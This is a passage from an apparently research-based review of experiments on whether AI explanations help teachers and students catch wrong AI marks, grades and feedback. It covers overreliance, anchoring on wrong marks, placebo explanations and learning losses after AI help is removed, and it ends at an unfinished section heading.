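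A randomized experiment gives better evidence that explanations themselves raise trust. In *Using explainable AI to unravel classroom dialogue analysis*, Wang, Bian and Chen (2024) studied 59 trainee teachers who were learning to analyse classroom talk with AI models. All of them began with the AI's analysis alone. Then 30 also received explanations, while the other 29 continued without them. The trainees who received explanations ended up with significantly higher trust and technology acceptance, and their reported mental load did not differ significantly from the other group's.

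Neither paper's abstract mentions wrong suggestions or lists catching errors as an outcome. The same explanations might have raised trust just as much if a third of the recommendations had been wrong. The results still matter to anyone who wants teachers to use a good system, since teachers who distrust it will ignore its good advice.

In a study from Swamy's thesis, *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, 56 teachers compared explanations from four interpretable models that predicted whether students would pass an online course. They rated each model on statements such as "This explanation lets me judge if I should trust the model." On that statement, the best model scored 3.78 out of 5 and the worst scored 3.28. The study measured how able teachers felt to judge the models, but it did not test whether they could.

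The other study interviewed 20 learning scientists, five of them in pilots, about sources that disagree. Each expert imagined teaching a course of more than 100 students and getting reports on three of them, first from two teaching assistants and then from two AI models. Each pair reached the same conclusion about the first two students, with slightly different reasons for the first and completely different reasons for the second. For the third, their conclusions differed too. The experts learned that both models had the same design and were 96.65% accurate. They were much more sensitive to disagreement between the models than to disagreement between the assistants.

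There is a case for this apparent double standard. Two assistants can notice different things about a student and both be right. But when two copies of a model learn from the same data and give different reasons, the difference may come only from the random numbers used to start training, which the thesis found can change explanations a great deal. The third case included a wrong prediction, since the two sources contradicted each other, but the interviewers asked the experts how they would decide whom to trust and did not test whether they could find the error.

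### Tutors facing wrong labels

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, did plant errors. They recruited 47 trained tutors, with an average age of 22, and 48 people from an online research platform. Everyone read short messages in which a tutor praised a student and judged whether the praise was effective, which by the study's guidelines means sincere, specific and focused on effort. They judged 20 messages without AI and 20 in each of four AI conditions. In those conditions, GPT-4 labelled each message as effective or not, either with no explanation, with written reasons, with highlighted phrases, or with both. Four of every 20 labels were wrong. These are the tutors' results:

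| What the tutors saw | Correct judgements | Errors when the AI label was wrong | Errors when the AI label was right | Seconds per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 69.6% | 51.6% | 25.1% | 6.7 |
| Label only | 70.3% | 66.0% | 20.6% | 5.9 |
| Label and written reasons | 72.6% | 75.0% | 15.6% | 10.3 |
| Label and highlights | 70.7% | 65.4% | 20.2% | 11.1 |
| Label, reasons and highlights | 72.9% | 71.8% | 16.0% | 11.9 |

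Written reasons made people in both groups significantly more likely to follow the label, whether it was right or wrong, but didn't significantly change their accuracy. This is a milder version of the invented example. Per 100 suggestions, adding written reasons to the label raised the number tutors accepted from about 77 to 83, and the number they judged correctly from about 70 to 73. Highlights had no significant effect on either kind of error.

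The first row is the baseline for the others. With no AI, tutors misjudged 51.6% of the messages that GPT-4 got wrong, but only 25.1% of those it got right, so the AI tended to fail on messages that people also found hard. Tutors given written reasons misjudged 75% of the wrongly labelled messages, but they would probably have made more than two-thirds of those errors without the AI. Without the baseline, someone would attribute all of them to the AI. The overlap also limits human review, because reviewers are less accurate on the messages the AI gets wrong, which are the ones they need to correct.

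The people from the online platform scored higher than the tutors, averaging 74.7% against 71.2%, by following the AI more. With both kinds of explanation, they accepted 91.7% of the right labels and 83.9% of the wrong ones, a gap of 7.8 points. When a system is right 80% of the time and people working alone are right about 70% of the time, deferring to it is a good way to raise a score, but it also means that human review adds very little. Neither group reached the 80% they would have got by accepting every label. Chen and colleagues ask whether such decisions need a person at all, and who would answer for the errors if they didn't.

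These results may not generalize far. Each person saw only four wrong labels in each condition, and the first five labels were always right, which may have encouraged trust. Some of the "wrong" labels were debatable, since the two senior tutors who helped set the answers had disagreed on some messages. GPT-4 is a 2023 model, and newer models make fewer mistakes and write more persuasively. Fewer mistakes would raise the scores of people who defer to the model, but wouldn't necessarily help anyone find the remaining mistakes.

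### Anchoring on a wrong mark

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees, is an obvious risk when the system fills in a mark before the teacher opens the essay.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested how 1,339 Greek teachers responded to wrong marks. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a mark of 5/10 and a list showing which of its five answers were correct. Some saw four correct answers, worth 8/10, so the mark was too harsh, while others saw one, worth 2/10, so it was too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the mark to a colleague or an AI system. The teachers then gave their own marks, and the researchers measured how far these were from the fair mark, which was three points for a teacher who kept the 5.

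| | Average distance from the fair mark, colleague's mark | Average distance from the fair mark, AI's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Mark too harsh | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Mark too lenient | 1.94 | 1.82 |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the distance was 0.30 points (22%) larger. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. The effect of the label on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, though some of these group differences are uncertain.

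The label's effect is smaller than the errors that remained in all four groups. Even with a colleague's mark, the average teacher was off by well over a point on a task that only required counting correct answers. Goulas and colleagues see strong anchoring in the distribution of marks, but the experiment can't show how much of the remaining error was anchoring because every group saw a 5 before marking the exercise. Some teachers may simply be reluctant to give anyone 2/10.

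The experiment also shows that a trust questionnaire can predict behaviour poorly. The teachers rated the AI less favourably than the human colleague, yet they were less willing to correct its harsh marks. In the paper's statistical analysis, the AI's perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks, which is hard to reconcile with teachers rating its ability below the colleague's. The teachers also gave these ratings after marking, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

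None of these teachers saw an explanation. The same researchers registered a separate trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025), to test almost exactly this section's question. It would compare teachers who see no AI mark, an AI mark, or an AI mark with a one-sentence rationale, and some of the marks would be wrong. They planned to recruit about 1,500 teachers, but the registry lists no results. The third group also gets extra information about the task and rubric, so if it does better, it will be unclear whether the rationale was responsible.

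Studies of agreement between human and AI markers can't show whether explanations help teachers tell good suggestions from bad ones. For example, *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (Olivos, Kamelski and Ascui-Gac, 2025) compared human and GPT marks for 70 handwritten exams. The human markers worked separately from GPT, so the study could measure agreement but not whether seeing an AI mark would have changed theirs. Olivos and colleagues suggest using the AI as a second marker that flags large disagreements for review, which requires the human mark to be independent.

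### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Explanations often raise acceptance without improving judgement. One possible reason is that people are busy and checking takes effort. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking the answer easier than working it out. If checking takes as much effort as doing the task, people will often skip it and either accept the suggestion or ignore it.

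The account was a response to discouraging results. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with AI help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was correct. One interpretation was that people are too trusting of anything that comes with reasons.

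In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues disputed this. People looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Solving a hard maze yourself takes a long time, but if the AI draws its route, you can quickly see whether it goes through a wall. In hard mazes, such explanations reduced overreliance. The benefit was smaller when the explanations were harder to understand, and paying people more for correct answers also reduced overreliance. People seemed to weigh the effort of checking against what they stood to gain.

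*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a general study, divides remedies for overreliance into those that get people to consider the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the AI system. It puts the work of Vasconcelos and colleagues in the second group, but a route drawn through a maze doesn't explain how the AI found it. The route is closer to a subject explanation, and it works because anyone can check it against the maze. This suggests that a teacher will usually get more help from "the student added the denominators, see line 2" than from an account of which features influenced the model.

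An explanation can also be easy to read but hard to check. Si and colleagues showed this in a 2023 fact-checking experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*. People worked faster with a language model's explanations than with search results and were about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. A fluent paragraph about a claim doesn't give readers a way to check it, so they have to already know the facts or look them up.

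The later experiments in education give the account mixed support. In the study by Chen and colleagues, tutors took 6.7 seconds to judge a message alone and 10.3 seconds with a label and written reasons. Because checking took longer than doing the task, the account correctly predicts that the reasons wouldn't reduce overreliance, but it doesn't explain why they increased it. Tutors who only wanted to save effort would have skipped the reasons and finished sooner. The tutors in the study took longer, and they followed more wrong labels, probably because the reasons persuaded some of them.

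The Greek experiment poses another problem for the account, because many teachers ended up far from the fair mark even though they could check it in a few seconds by counting. One reasonable explanation is that they had little to gain from being careful, since no real student was affected and the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity for each completed survey. If so, people need a reason to check a suggestion as well as a quick way to do it.

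### A teacher with 30 essays

Suppose a teacher needs 12 minutes to mark an essay, eight to read it and four to decide on a mark and write a comment. Thirty essays take six hours. An AI system now supplies a mark and a rationale for each one, and the teacher has several ways to use them:

| What the teacher does | Minutes per essay | Total | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks without AI | 12 | 6 hours | Not applicable |
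| Reads the essay and the rationale, then decides | 10 | 5 hours | Most errors the teacher would recognize |
| Reads the rationale and looks up the passages it cites | 3 | 1.5 hours | Misquotations and misread passages |
| Reads only the rationale | 1 | 30 minutes | Rationales that contradict themselves or the mark |

These times are invented, but the problem is realistic. Checking the marks properly saves the teacher only an hour, because most of the work of marking an essay is reading it. Reading only the rationales saves 5.5 hours and feels like checking. If three of the 30 marks are wrong, reading every essay takes an extra 4.5 hours, or 90 minutes for each error caught. If a better system gets only one mark wrong, catching it takes the whole 4.5 hours. A more accurate system therefore gives the teacher less reason to check, even though a wrong mark does the same harm to the student who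 gets it.

References to specific passages help teachers check an AI's rationale, much as a route drawn through a maze helps someone check the solution. A teacher can check in seconds whether the second paragraph misquotes a source, but has to read the whole essay to confirm that it never considers an objection.

Teaching assistants raised the same concern about a prototype that explains its marks. Keulemans, Meller and colleagues (2026), in *The X-AIssessment Assistant*, showed seven of them AI scores with a short explanation for each criterion and a graph of the system's confidence. Four worried about the workload, because the explanations were short individually but long in total. Three thought the AI would save time on language and referencing style, and one said of those criteria, "You can almost blindly accept it." They kept this preference even after learning that the system agreed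 with human markers less on language than on content. Seven people are too few to show how common this is, but it is an example of transparency about a system failing to change what people planned to check.

Some errors wouldn't show up in any single rationale. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) found a correlation of 0.97 between AI and human total scores on handwritten university exams. But even with detailed rubrics, the AI's scores were 0.68 marks too high on average. The correlation doesn't reflect this, because adding the same amount to every score would leave it unchanged. A teacher reading the rationales might miss it too, since each one could describe its exam accurately and still come with a slightly generous mark.

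The differences can be much larger. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), two models that correlated equally well with human scores differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Asking a model to mark an essay repeatedly and averaging its scores made them more stable but no more accurate. Comparing the model's scores with human marks for a sample of essays and correcting for the difference did improve accuracy. A sample of 30 to 100 essays was enough to remove most of the error that this method could remove.

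For a teacher with 30 essays, that means marking the whole class by hand. A department could share the work by reusing a set of marked essays across classes, as long as the rubric stays the same. The department would also need to repeat the comparison when the provider updates the model, because one update in the study shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale.

A teacher working alone can still choose which essays to check closely. A small marking error matters most near a grade boundary, where it can change the student's grade. At ten minutes each, the teacher could read the six essays closest to a boundary in an hour, preferably deciding on a mark before looking at the AI's. That would probably protect students better than spending half an hour reading all 30 rationales.

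## Do explanations help students judge the feedback they receive?

Students are poorly equipped to check AI feedback, because a student who knew enough to spot a wrong explanation would probably not have needed help. Suppose a student writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, and the system tells them to add the numerators and multiply the denominators, which gives 2/6. To someone who can't add fractions, this looks as good as the correct method. The student could catch the error by noticing that 2/6 is less than 1/2, but a student who thought to check this would probably have caught 2/5 the same way.

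Students know what they were trying to do, so they can object when the system misinterprets their reasoning. But this knowledge doesn't help them recognize a false claim about fractions.

### When the grader accepts a wrong answer

Li, Hsu and colleagues, in *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (2023), studied what students do when an automatic grader makes a mistake. Students in an introductory programming course read short pieces of Python code and described in plain English what the code did. The grader, a simple statistical model based on words and pairs of words, marked each description right or wrong. It was about 87% accurate, which is about as accurate as the course's teaching assistants. Whatever the mark, students then saw some model answers and sometimes a labelled diagram of the code. This gave them a subject explanation they could use to check the mark.

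To make sure that more students met errors, the researchers set the software to accept every answer to two of the practice questions and reject every answer to two others. Twenty-nine students worked with an interviewer, and 36 took an online survey. All of them then answered slightly altered versions of the same questions. These are the researchers' estimates of how often students got the altered question right:

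| What happened on the practice question | Interviews | Online survey |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, marked wrong | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| Wrong answer, marked right | 28.8% | 16.3% |
| Right answer, marked right | 67.1% | 67.0% |
| Right answer, marked wrong | 61.7% | 36.3% |

When the grader accepted wrong answers, it did harm largely because students didn't notice the error. In the survey, students recognized that their answer was wrong an estimated 75% of the time when the grader rejected it, but only 20% of the time when the grader accepted it. With an interviewer present, the figures were 73% and 37%. Whenever the grader accepted a wrong answer, the screen also showed model answers that contradicted the mark. Students who spent longer on the feedback were more likely to catch the error, but survey students moved on within seven seconds in half of these cases. Some interviewees read the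 model answers and still called their own wrong answers "similar".

Stronger students were no better at noticing when the grader accepted their wrong answers. Among survey students who had this happen, about 18% of those expecting an A noticed, compared with 28% of the others. The researchers suspect that the stronger students believed the grader more readily because they were more confident in their wrong answers. At the other extreme, one interviewee who got every question wrong admitted not knowing enough to tell whether the grader was correct, and agreed with it by default.

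Rejecting a right answer lowered survey students' later scores even more than accepting a wrong one, but it did less damage to their understanding. In 22 of the 23 cases where the grader rejected a right answer and the student then got the altered question wrong, the new answer still showed that the student understood the code, and the problem was usually the wording. But after the grader accepted a wrong answer, 60% of the later wrong answers repeated the original mistake or added to it.

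These are estimates from a small study. The researchers couldn't randomly assign students to write wrong answers, so they adjusted for differences such as students' confidence and expected grades. But the study comes closer than most to testing whether an explanation helps students judge a mark, and in it an accurate explanation did little for most students once they saw that they had been marked "right". Li and colleagues suggest explaining acceptances in more detail, for instance by telling students which words the grader took as naming the code's input. A student who had meant something else would then have a specific claim to disagree with.

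### Doubting the wrong marks

Students may also be bad at guessing which marks to doubt. In *Attitudes Surrounding an Imperfect AI Autograder* (2021), Hsu, Li and colleagues surveyed or interviewed 70 students who had used a similar grader for homework and exams at the same university. Over 75% thought it looked for keywords. This was partly true, but the grader also counted some words against an answer. One interviewee wrote long answers to include as many keywords as possible, although longer answers tended to score lower.

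The grader rejected 10% of right answers and accepted 15% of wrong ones. Its other accuracy figures imply that only about 35% of all answers were right, so 1,000 answers would come out roughly like this:

| | Marked right | Marked wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 315 | 35 | 350 |
| Wrong answers | 98 | 552 | 650 |
| Total | 413 | 587 | 1,000 |

Students underestimated the grader's accuracy when it marked an answer wrong and overestimated it when it marked an answer right. Its "wrong" marks were correct 94% of the time (552 of 587), but the students' average guess was 55%. Its "right" marks were correct only 76% of the time, but their average guess was 85%. Of the 22 interviewees, 19 had never considered that the grader might accept a wrong answer.

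Students who lose a point unfairly have a reason to complain, and other students read their complaints on the course forum, but students who gain a point unfairly have no reason to report it, even if they notice. The course instructor had tuned the grader to accept doubtful answers, believing that unfair rejections did more harm. The later results suggest that accepting wrong answers does more harm to learning.

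Students' willingness to challenge a machine doesn't solve this problem. In EdSurge's *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, a teacher describes students who are much quicker to say the AI got something wrong than to challenge the teacher. In the teacher's examples, the tool had missed work because a screenshot was cropped or the writing was faint, and the students wanted their points back. It's also unclear whether students generally treat AI mistakes differently. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) found no consistent difference between how computer science students reacted to mistakes by a tutor they believed was human and by one they believed was an AI.

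### Telling students how accurate the grader is

Telling students how a grader works might correct any false theories they have about it. Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*. The students were in an introductory programming course, and the questions again asked them to describe code. This time, GPT-4 graded the answers and wrote feedback on how to improve them.

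The researchers randomly assigned 81 students to read a notice about the grader and 74 to a control group, who learned only that an AI would mark their work. The notice described how course staff and researchers had checked the student data used to develop the grader. It said the grader was about as accurate as human graders and judged overall meaning instead of looking for keywords. These students then took a short quiz on the notice, with several attempts at each question. During the exercise, they also saw how accurate the grader had been on each question and how many real answers the researchers had tested it on.

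Afterwards, both groups rated a series of statements from −2 (disagree) to 2 (agree). These are some of the average ratings:

| Statement | Told about the grader | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| The grading was accurate | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| The feedback was helpful | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| I like these graders | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| I want them for exam preparation | 1.07 | 0.95 |
| I want them to grade my exams | 0.78 | 0.84 |

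Only the difference in perceived accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.027). The difference in helpfulness was close to significant (p = 0.083). Students who knew more about the grader were no more willing to let it mark their exams, and they didn't do significantly better on a short test after the exercise. They complained about strictness roughly as often as the control group.

The gain in perceived accuracy is a third of a point on a five-point scale, and it may overstate how much students' opinions changed. The researchers had told students that the grader was accurate and quizzed them on this before asking whether it was accurate, so some may have repeated what they had read. The researchers also compared the groups on nine statements. If the notice had no effect and the nine ratings were independent, at least one difference this strong would turn up about a fifth of the time.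 Chance is a less convincing explanation, though, because the difference appeared on the statement that the notice was most likely to affect.

Both groups were already fairly willing to have the grader mark their exams. Orgill and colleagues suggest this may be because students in the course could already appeal to staff. If so, an appeals process may do more than a notice to make students comfortable with AI marking.

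The study did not test whether students could spot the grader's errors. Students probably underrate the grader's accuracy when it rejects their answers, so a higher rating could be an improvement. But it would be harmful if students also became more willing to believe the grader when it marks a wrong answer as right. The notice advised students to reword an answer if the grader marked it as incorrect, but didn't warn them that the grader might accept a wrong answer. Since the accuracy figures varied by question, researchers could use the same design to test whether students doubt the grader more on questions where it is less accurate.

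#### How much disclosure do students trust?

An older experiment suggests that disclosure matters most to disappointed students, and that they can be told too much. It began with a university class in which some teaching assistants marked more harshly than others. Students calmed down when the instructor promised to adjust the grades statistically, then got upset again when they saw the original and adjusted grades side by side.

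Kizilcec, in *How Much Information?* (2016), recreated this in an online course where students graded each other's essays and an algorithm adjusted the results for harsh or unreliable graders. The 103 students whose results counted got one of three messages at random. With little disclosure, they saw only their grade and the statement that it came from their peers. With some disclosure, they also read that an algorithm had corrected for bias and accuracy. With full disclosure, they also saw the individual peer grades and how the algorithm had changed them. Kizilcec then combined their ratings of the process into a trust score from 0 to 6:

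| Disclosure | Grade lower than expected | Grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Some | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Full | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Across all students, the amount of disclosure made no significant difference to trust. But students who got a lower grade than they had given themselves trusted the system as much as everyone else did with some disclosure, and less with little or full disclosure. The extra detail in full disclosure may have confused them or drawn their attention back to the grade they were unhappy with.

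This advice was useful for designers who wanted students' trust, but it isn't clear that the trust was deserved. A student might be disappointed because they overrated their own essay or because the peers and the algorithm graded it wrongly. The explanation in the middle condition would have reassured the student in either case. Seeing the individual grades lowered trust, but a student who was graded wrongly would need them to challenge the result. The groups were also small, with 103 students divided among six, and Kizilcec called for replications in other settings. The 2026 experiment with the GPT-4 grader doesn't provide one, since it didn't separate students who were disappointed with their marks from those who weren't.

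### Placebo explanations

People sometimes respond to the presence of an explanation instead of its content. A sentence that begins "This is recommended because" may be reassuring whatever comes next. Comparing suggestions with and without explanations can't separate these effects, so some researchers add a placebo explanation, which looks real but contains no useful information. If a real explanation does better than the placebo, its content probably made the difference, but if it only does better than no explanation, students may just like being given a reason.

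Ooge, Kato and Verbert used this design in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, with 37 students aged 13 to 18 on a maths website that recommended exercises. Twelve students got real explanations. They read that the exercise matched their level, and they saw an estimate of how many attempts they would need and a chart of how many attempts similar students had needed. Another 12 read only that the website's algorithm had calculated the recommendation. The remaining 13 got no explanation.

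The real explanations significantly raised a trust score based on many questions, compared with both the placebo and no explanation. The score combined students' ratings of the website's competence, goodwill, honesty and transparency with their intention to return. Including transparency makes the increase less surprising, because students who read an explanation should find the website more transparent, but ratings of competence also rose. When the researchers asked students directly whether they trusted the recommendations, the real explanations made no significant difference.

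The placebo explanation didn't significantly raise trust on either measure, and some students noticed that it explained nothing. But students who got either the real or the placebo explanation accepted more recommendations than students who got none, who more often went back to the list and chose an exercise themselves. The placebo apparently changed what students did without changing how much they said they trusted the website. Each group had only 12 or 13 students, so the study needs repeating. If the result holds up, a school that counts accepted suggestions as a sign of understanding could be including some that students accepted only because an empty explanation came with them.

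Students who got the real explanation read that the exercise matched their level, but the software aimed for exercises slightly above it. This hardly matters for choosing a maths exercise, and Ooge and colleagues note that a poor recommendation does a student very little harm. The experiment also didn't include deliberately bad recommendations, so it can't show whether real explanations would have helped students reject them.

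#### Students who don't ask for explanations

When Conati and colleagues added explanations to the hints in their constraint-satisfaction tutor, students viewed the hints more favourably. The effect on learning, however, depended on the student's characteristics, an early sign that the same explanation wouldn't suit everyone.

Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, followed this up with students who scored low on conscientiousness and need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Earlier work had found that these students rarely asked for explanations, even though they would benefit from them. Tailoring the explanations to these students led them to use the explanations more, understand the hints better, and learn more.

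This result is among the more encouraging for explaining the system itself, because the explanations covered why and how the tutor chose a hint. But students who understand a hint may still not know when to ignore it. Tailoring also requires the software to know something about a student's personality. Ooge and colleagues point out that this is sensitive with children, who may need their parents' consent to share such information.

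### Do students learn more from explained AI support?

A student might learn from explanations without getting better at judging the AI. In *Explainable AI as an Interactional Resource*, a small 2026 experiment, Tianyi Chen randomly assigned 72 undergraduates to three groups of 24. All took three half-hour online lessons in the programming language R. One group had no AI help, one could ask an AI system that gave short answers without reasons, and one could ask an AI system that explained its answers step by step.

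For example, R gives no average for a list of numbers if one of them is missing. When a student asked why, the short-answer system gave the corrected line of code with a brief statement that this was the fix. The explaining system pointed out that the list had a missing value, described how R handles missing values in arithmetic, and showed how the correction changed this.

After adjusting for scores on an earlier test, students who got explained answers did significantly better on a test of conceptual understanding than students who got short answers (p = 0.031) and students without AI (p = 0.025). Short answers gave no detectable benefit over having no AI (a difference of 0.16 points, compared with 3.53 for explained answers). Students who got explanations were also more engaged than those without AI, but not significantly more than those who got short answers.

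Random assignment and the comparison with unexplained AI make this a better test of learning than a satisfaction survey. It supports what teachers would expect, that students understand more when they get reasons along with an answer. But the results are preliminary, the lessons were short, and no later test checked whether the gains lasted. The researcher also wrote the test, which included questions about the logic behind solutions, a skill that students had practiced by reading the explained answers.

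The explained answers also contained more teaching, so students might have learned just as much from extra examples of the same length or from a textbook page. A placebo group that got longer replies without reasoning would help to settle this, much as one did for the maths exercises.

This study used subject explanations, which showed how R works, not why the AI system had produced its answer, although the paper calls this condition "explainable AI". The results therefore don't show that describing an AI system's workings helps students learn. They also don't show that students could judge the system's answers, because both systems drew on selected course materials and two instructors checked a sample of the replies in advance. Chen lists misplaced trust and the illusion of understanding as risks to study next. If some of the explanations had been wrong, the students who read them most carefully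 might have been the most likely to learn the mistakes.

### Explainability pitfalls

Today's best models seldom make mistakes in introductory programming or school arithmetic, so the crude errors of older automated graders are becoming less common. But feedback can be correct about the subject and still explain it badly. Knight, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in language learning in *Ceci n'est pas une explication*. They use "explainability pitfalls" to mean AI explanations that seem helpful but have serious flaws, which students and even teachers can find hard to detect.

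Suppose a student learning English writes "We was waiting for an hour", and the system replies, "Use 'were', because it is the past tense of 'be'." The correction is right for standard English, but the explanation doesn't justify it, since "was" is also a past tense of "be". The verb should be "were" because the subject is "we". A student who believes the explanation might go on to write "I were waiting" and think the rule allows it. Nothing in the reply would alert the student to the faulty explanation, and any textbook would confirm that the corrected sentence is right.

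Knight and colleagues work mostly at Oxford University Press, which publishes language courses, and are building a test of AI systems for language teaching called L2-Bench. Part of it covers feedback, which they divide into six dimensions. The last column below applies each one to the invented reply:

| Dimension | What good feedback does | How the reply could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | Identifies the right kind of error | It treats a problem of agreement as a problem of tense |
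| Awareness of appropriacy | Considers whether the wording suits the situation | It ignores that "we was" is normal in some dialects and could suit a character in a story |
| Causes of error | Suggests why the student made the error | It doesn't consider whether the student's first language uses one verb form for every subject |
| Prioritization | Concentrates on what will help most | It arrives with ten other corrections, and the student skims them all |
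| Guidance for improvement | Helps the student do better next time | It fixes this sentence but gives a bad rule for the next one |
| Supporting self-regulation | Encourages students to check their own work | It supplies the answer without asking the student to find the subject of the verb |

A marking scheme that only checks corrections would give this reply full credit. The dimensions also catch failures where there is nothing to correct. Knight and colleagues give the example of a job application with perfect grammar that is far too informal. A system that finds no errors in it is right about the grammar, but the student may still not get the job. A student who doesn't yet know how formal English sounds can't tell that the feedback left out the main problem.

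They also warn against confidently giving one diagnosis when several are plausible. A student who uses the wrong past form of a verb might not know the form, might have misunderstood what the context requires, or might have overlooked the verb's subject. Each of these problems calls for different help. As with the fractions sum, asking the student is one way to find out, but a system that confidently states a single cause gives the student little reason to suggest another.

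There is little evidence of how often this happens. Knight and colleagues report patterns they noticed in a preliminary evaluation of leading AI models, including overcorrection and feedback too vague to act on. They give no error rates, so their paper can't show whether one model is better than another, or whether AI does worse than a busy teacher, who could easily write the same poor explanation of "were". They also don't measure how many students would notice. Their benchmark so far tests only single exchanges, but a student might not reveal for several lessons that they had learned the wrong rule.

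## Do people notice how AI suggestions change their abilities and opinions?

Students who accept good suggestions hand in better work and may take this as evidence that they have improved. People who write with autocomplete may likewise assume the finished essay reflects what they think. Both groups have to separate their own contribution from the AI's. In experiments on opinions, most people denied that suggestions had influenced them, even though their views had shifted on average. The results for abilities are more mixed, and in one trial students judged the effect of AI on their test scores quite accurately.

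### Measuring calibration

Calibration, the match between people's confidence and their results, can look perfect on average and still be poor. Suppose two students each solve 20 fraction sums without help and say how sure they are of every answer before they see any marks. Each is 90% sure of ten answers and 60% sure of the other ten:

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers among the ten they were 90% sure of | 6 | 6 |
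| Right answers among the ten they were 60% sure of | 5 | 9 |
| Average confidence | 75% | 75% |
| Sums solved | 55% | 75% |
| Overconfidence | 20 points | 0 points |
| Average gap at each level of confidence | 20 points | 30 points |

Both students expect to get 15 sums right. Student A gets 11, which is 20 percentage points fewer than expected. Student B gets exactly 15, but is right less often when nearly sure than when doubtful. If Student B had time to check only ten answers before handing in the test, they would pick the ten doubtful ones, find one mistake and miss the other four. The last row of the table shows this problem because it averages the sizes of the gaps at the two levels of confidence, so a positive gap can't cancel a negative one.

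To find out whether AI help affects calibration, researchers also need a group that worked without it, since people can overrate their knowledge after reading a textbook too. Few experiments collect all this data. Some compare a single rating of understanding with a test score, and many measure only what people can do after the help stops.

### Performance after the help stops

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied how access to GPT-4, a 2023 model, affected nearly a thousand high school students practising maths. Some students used GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface, and others used GPT Tutor, which had extra instructions designed to protect learning. Compared with students who had no AI, practice grades were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. After the researchers removed the AI, students who had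 used GPT Base scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI access. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented this loss.

A 17% drop would take a student from 60 marks to about 50. Students in the GPT Base group who judged their progress by their practice grades would have thought they were well ahead of students without AI, when on average they were behind.

In a newer experiment, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked US adults to solve 12 fraction problems with or without a GPT-5 assistant. The assistant had the solutions, so participants could get one just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the control group.

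Much of that gap may have come from which participants the researchers excluded. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove people who couldn't do basic fractions. But people with AI could pass by copying its answers. The researchers excluded 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so more of the weakest participants probably stayed in the AI group.

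In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues fixed this by testing everyone before offering any help. The gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%), which was still statistically significant but amounts to less than a fifth of a problem per person. People who had used AI also skipped significantly more problems in the first experiment (20% against 11%), but in the second the difference was smaller and not significant (10% against 7%).

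Most of the loss was among people who said they had mainly asked for answers:

| Group | Share of the AI group | Final problems solved | Change from the first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly asked for answers | 61% | 65% | −11 points |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | +5 points |
| Said they didn't use the AI | 12% | 89% | +11 points |
| Control group | – | 77% | +1 point |

People chose how to use the assistant, so the table doesn't prove that asking for hints protects anyone. The groups had similar scores on the first test, but the people who ignored the AI may have been more motivated, which matters because nobody's pay depended on getting answers right. Participants more likely missed some practice or lost the patience to work problems out than forgot how to subtract fractions after fifteen minutes with a chatbot. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI had led them to expect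 immediate answers.

#### Withdrawing prompts from student reviewers

An older paper, *Impact of AI assistance on student agency* (Darvishi, Khosravi and colleagues, 2024), reports the experiment closest to AI-suggested responses. It included 1,625 students in 10 courses who reviewed one another's work. For the first four weeks, software prompted students to improve any comment that was too general or not detailed enough. For instance, it might have prompted a reviewer who wrote "Good question, well done" to add a specific suggestion. For the next four weeks, the researchers randomly divided the students into four groups, which got the prompts, a self-monitoring checklist, both, or neither.

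Students who lost the prompts and got no replacement wrote worse reviews than students who kept them. According to PsyPost's *Students tend to rely on AI rather than learn from it*, the reviews from students without prompts were shorter, less relevant and more like their own earlier comments, and the system flagged more of them for revision. But these students didn't spend significantly less time on each review, so laziness doesn't fully explain the drop. Darvishi and colleagues concluded that a checklist could help students who had lost the prompts but was less effective than the prompts, and that adding a checklist to the prompts made no significant difference.

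After four weeks of prompts, students had not learned to review as well without them. A student whose reviews were good during those weeks could easily have believed they had learned to. Because every student began with the prompts, the experiment can't show whether the prompts left students worse at reviewing than if they had never seen them. The data come from 2020, before ChatGPT, and the software used rules and measures of text similarity. A current model could write the improved comment itself, which would leave the student even less to practise.

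#### A trial that found a gain

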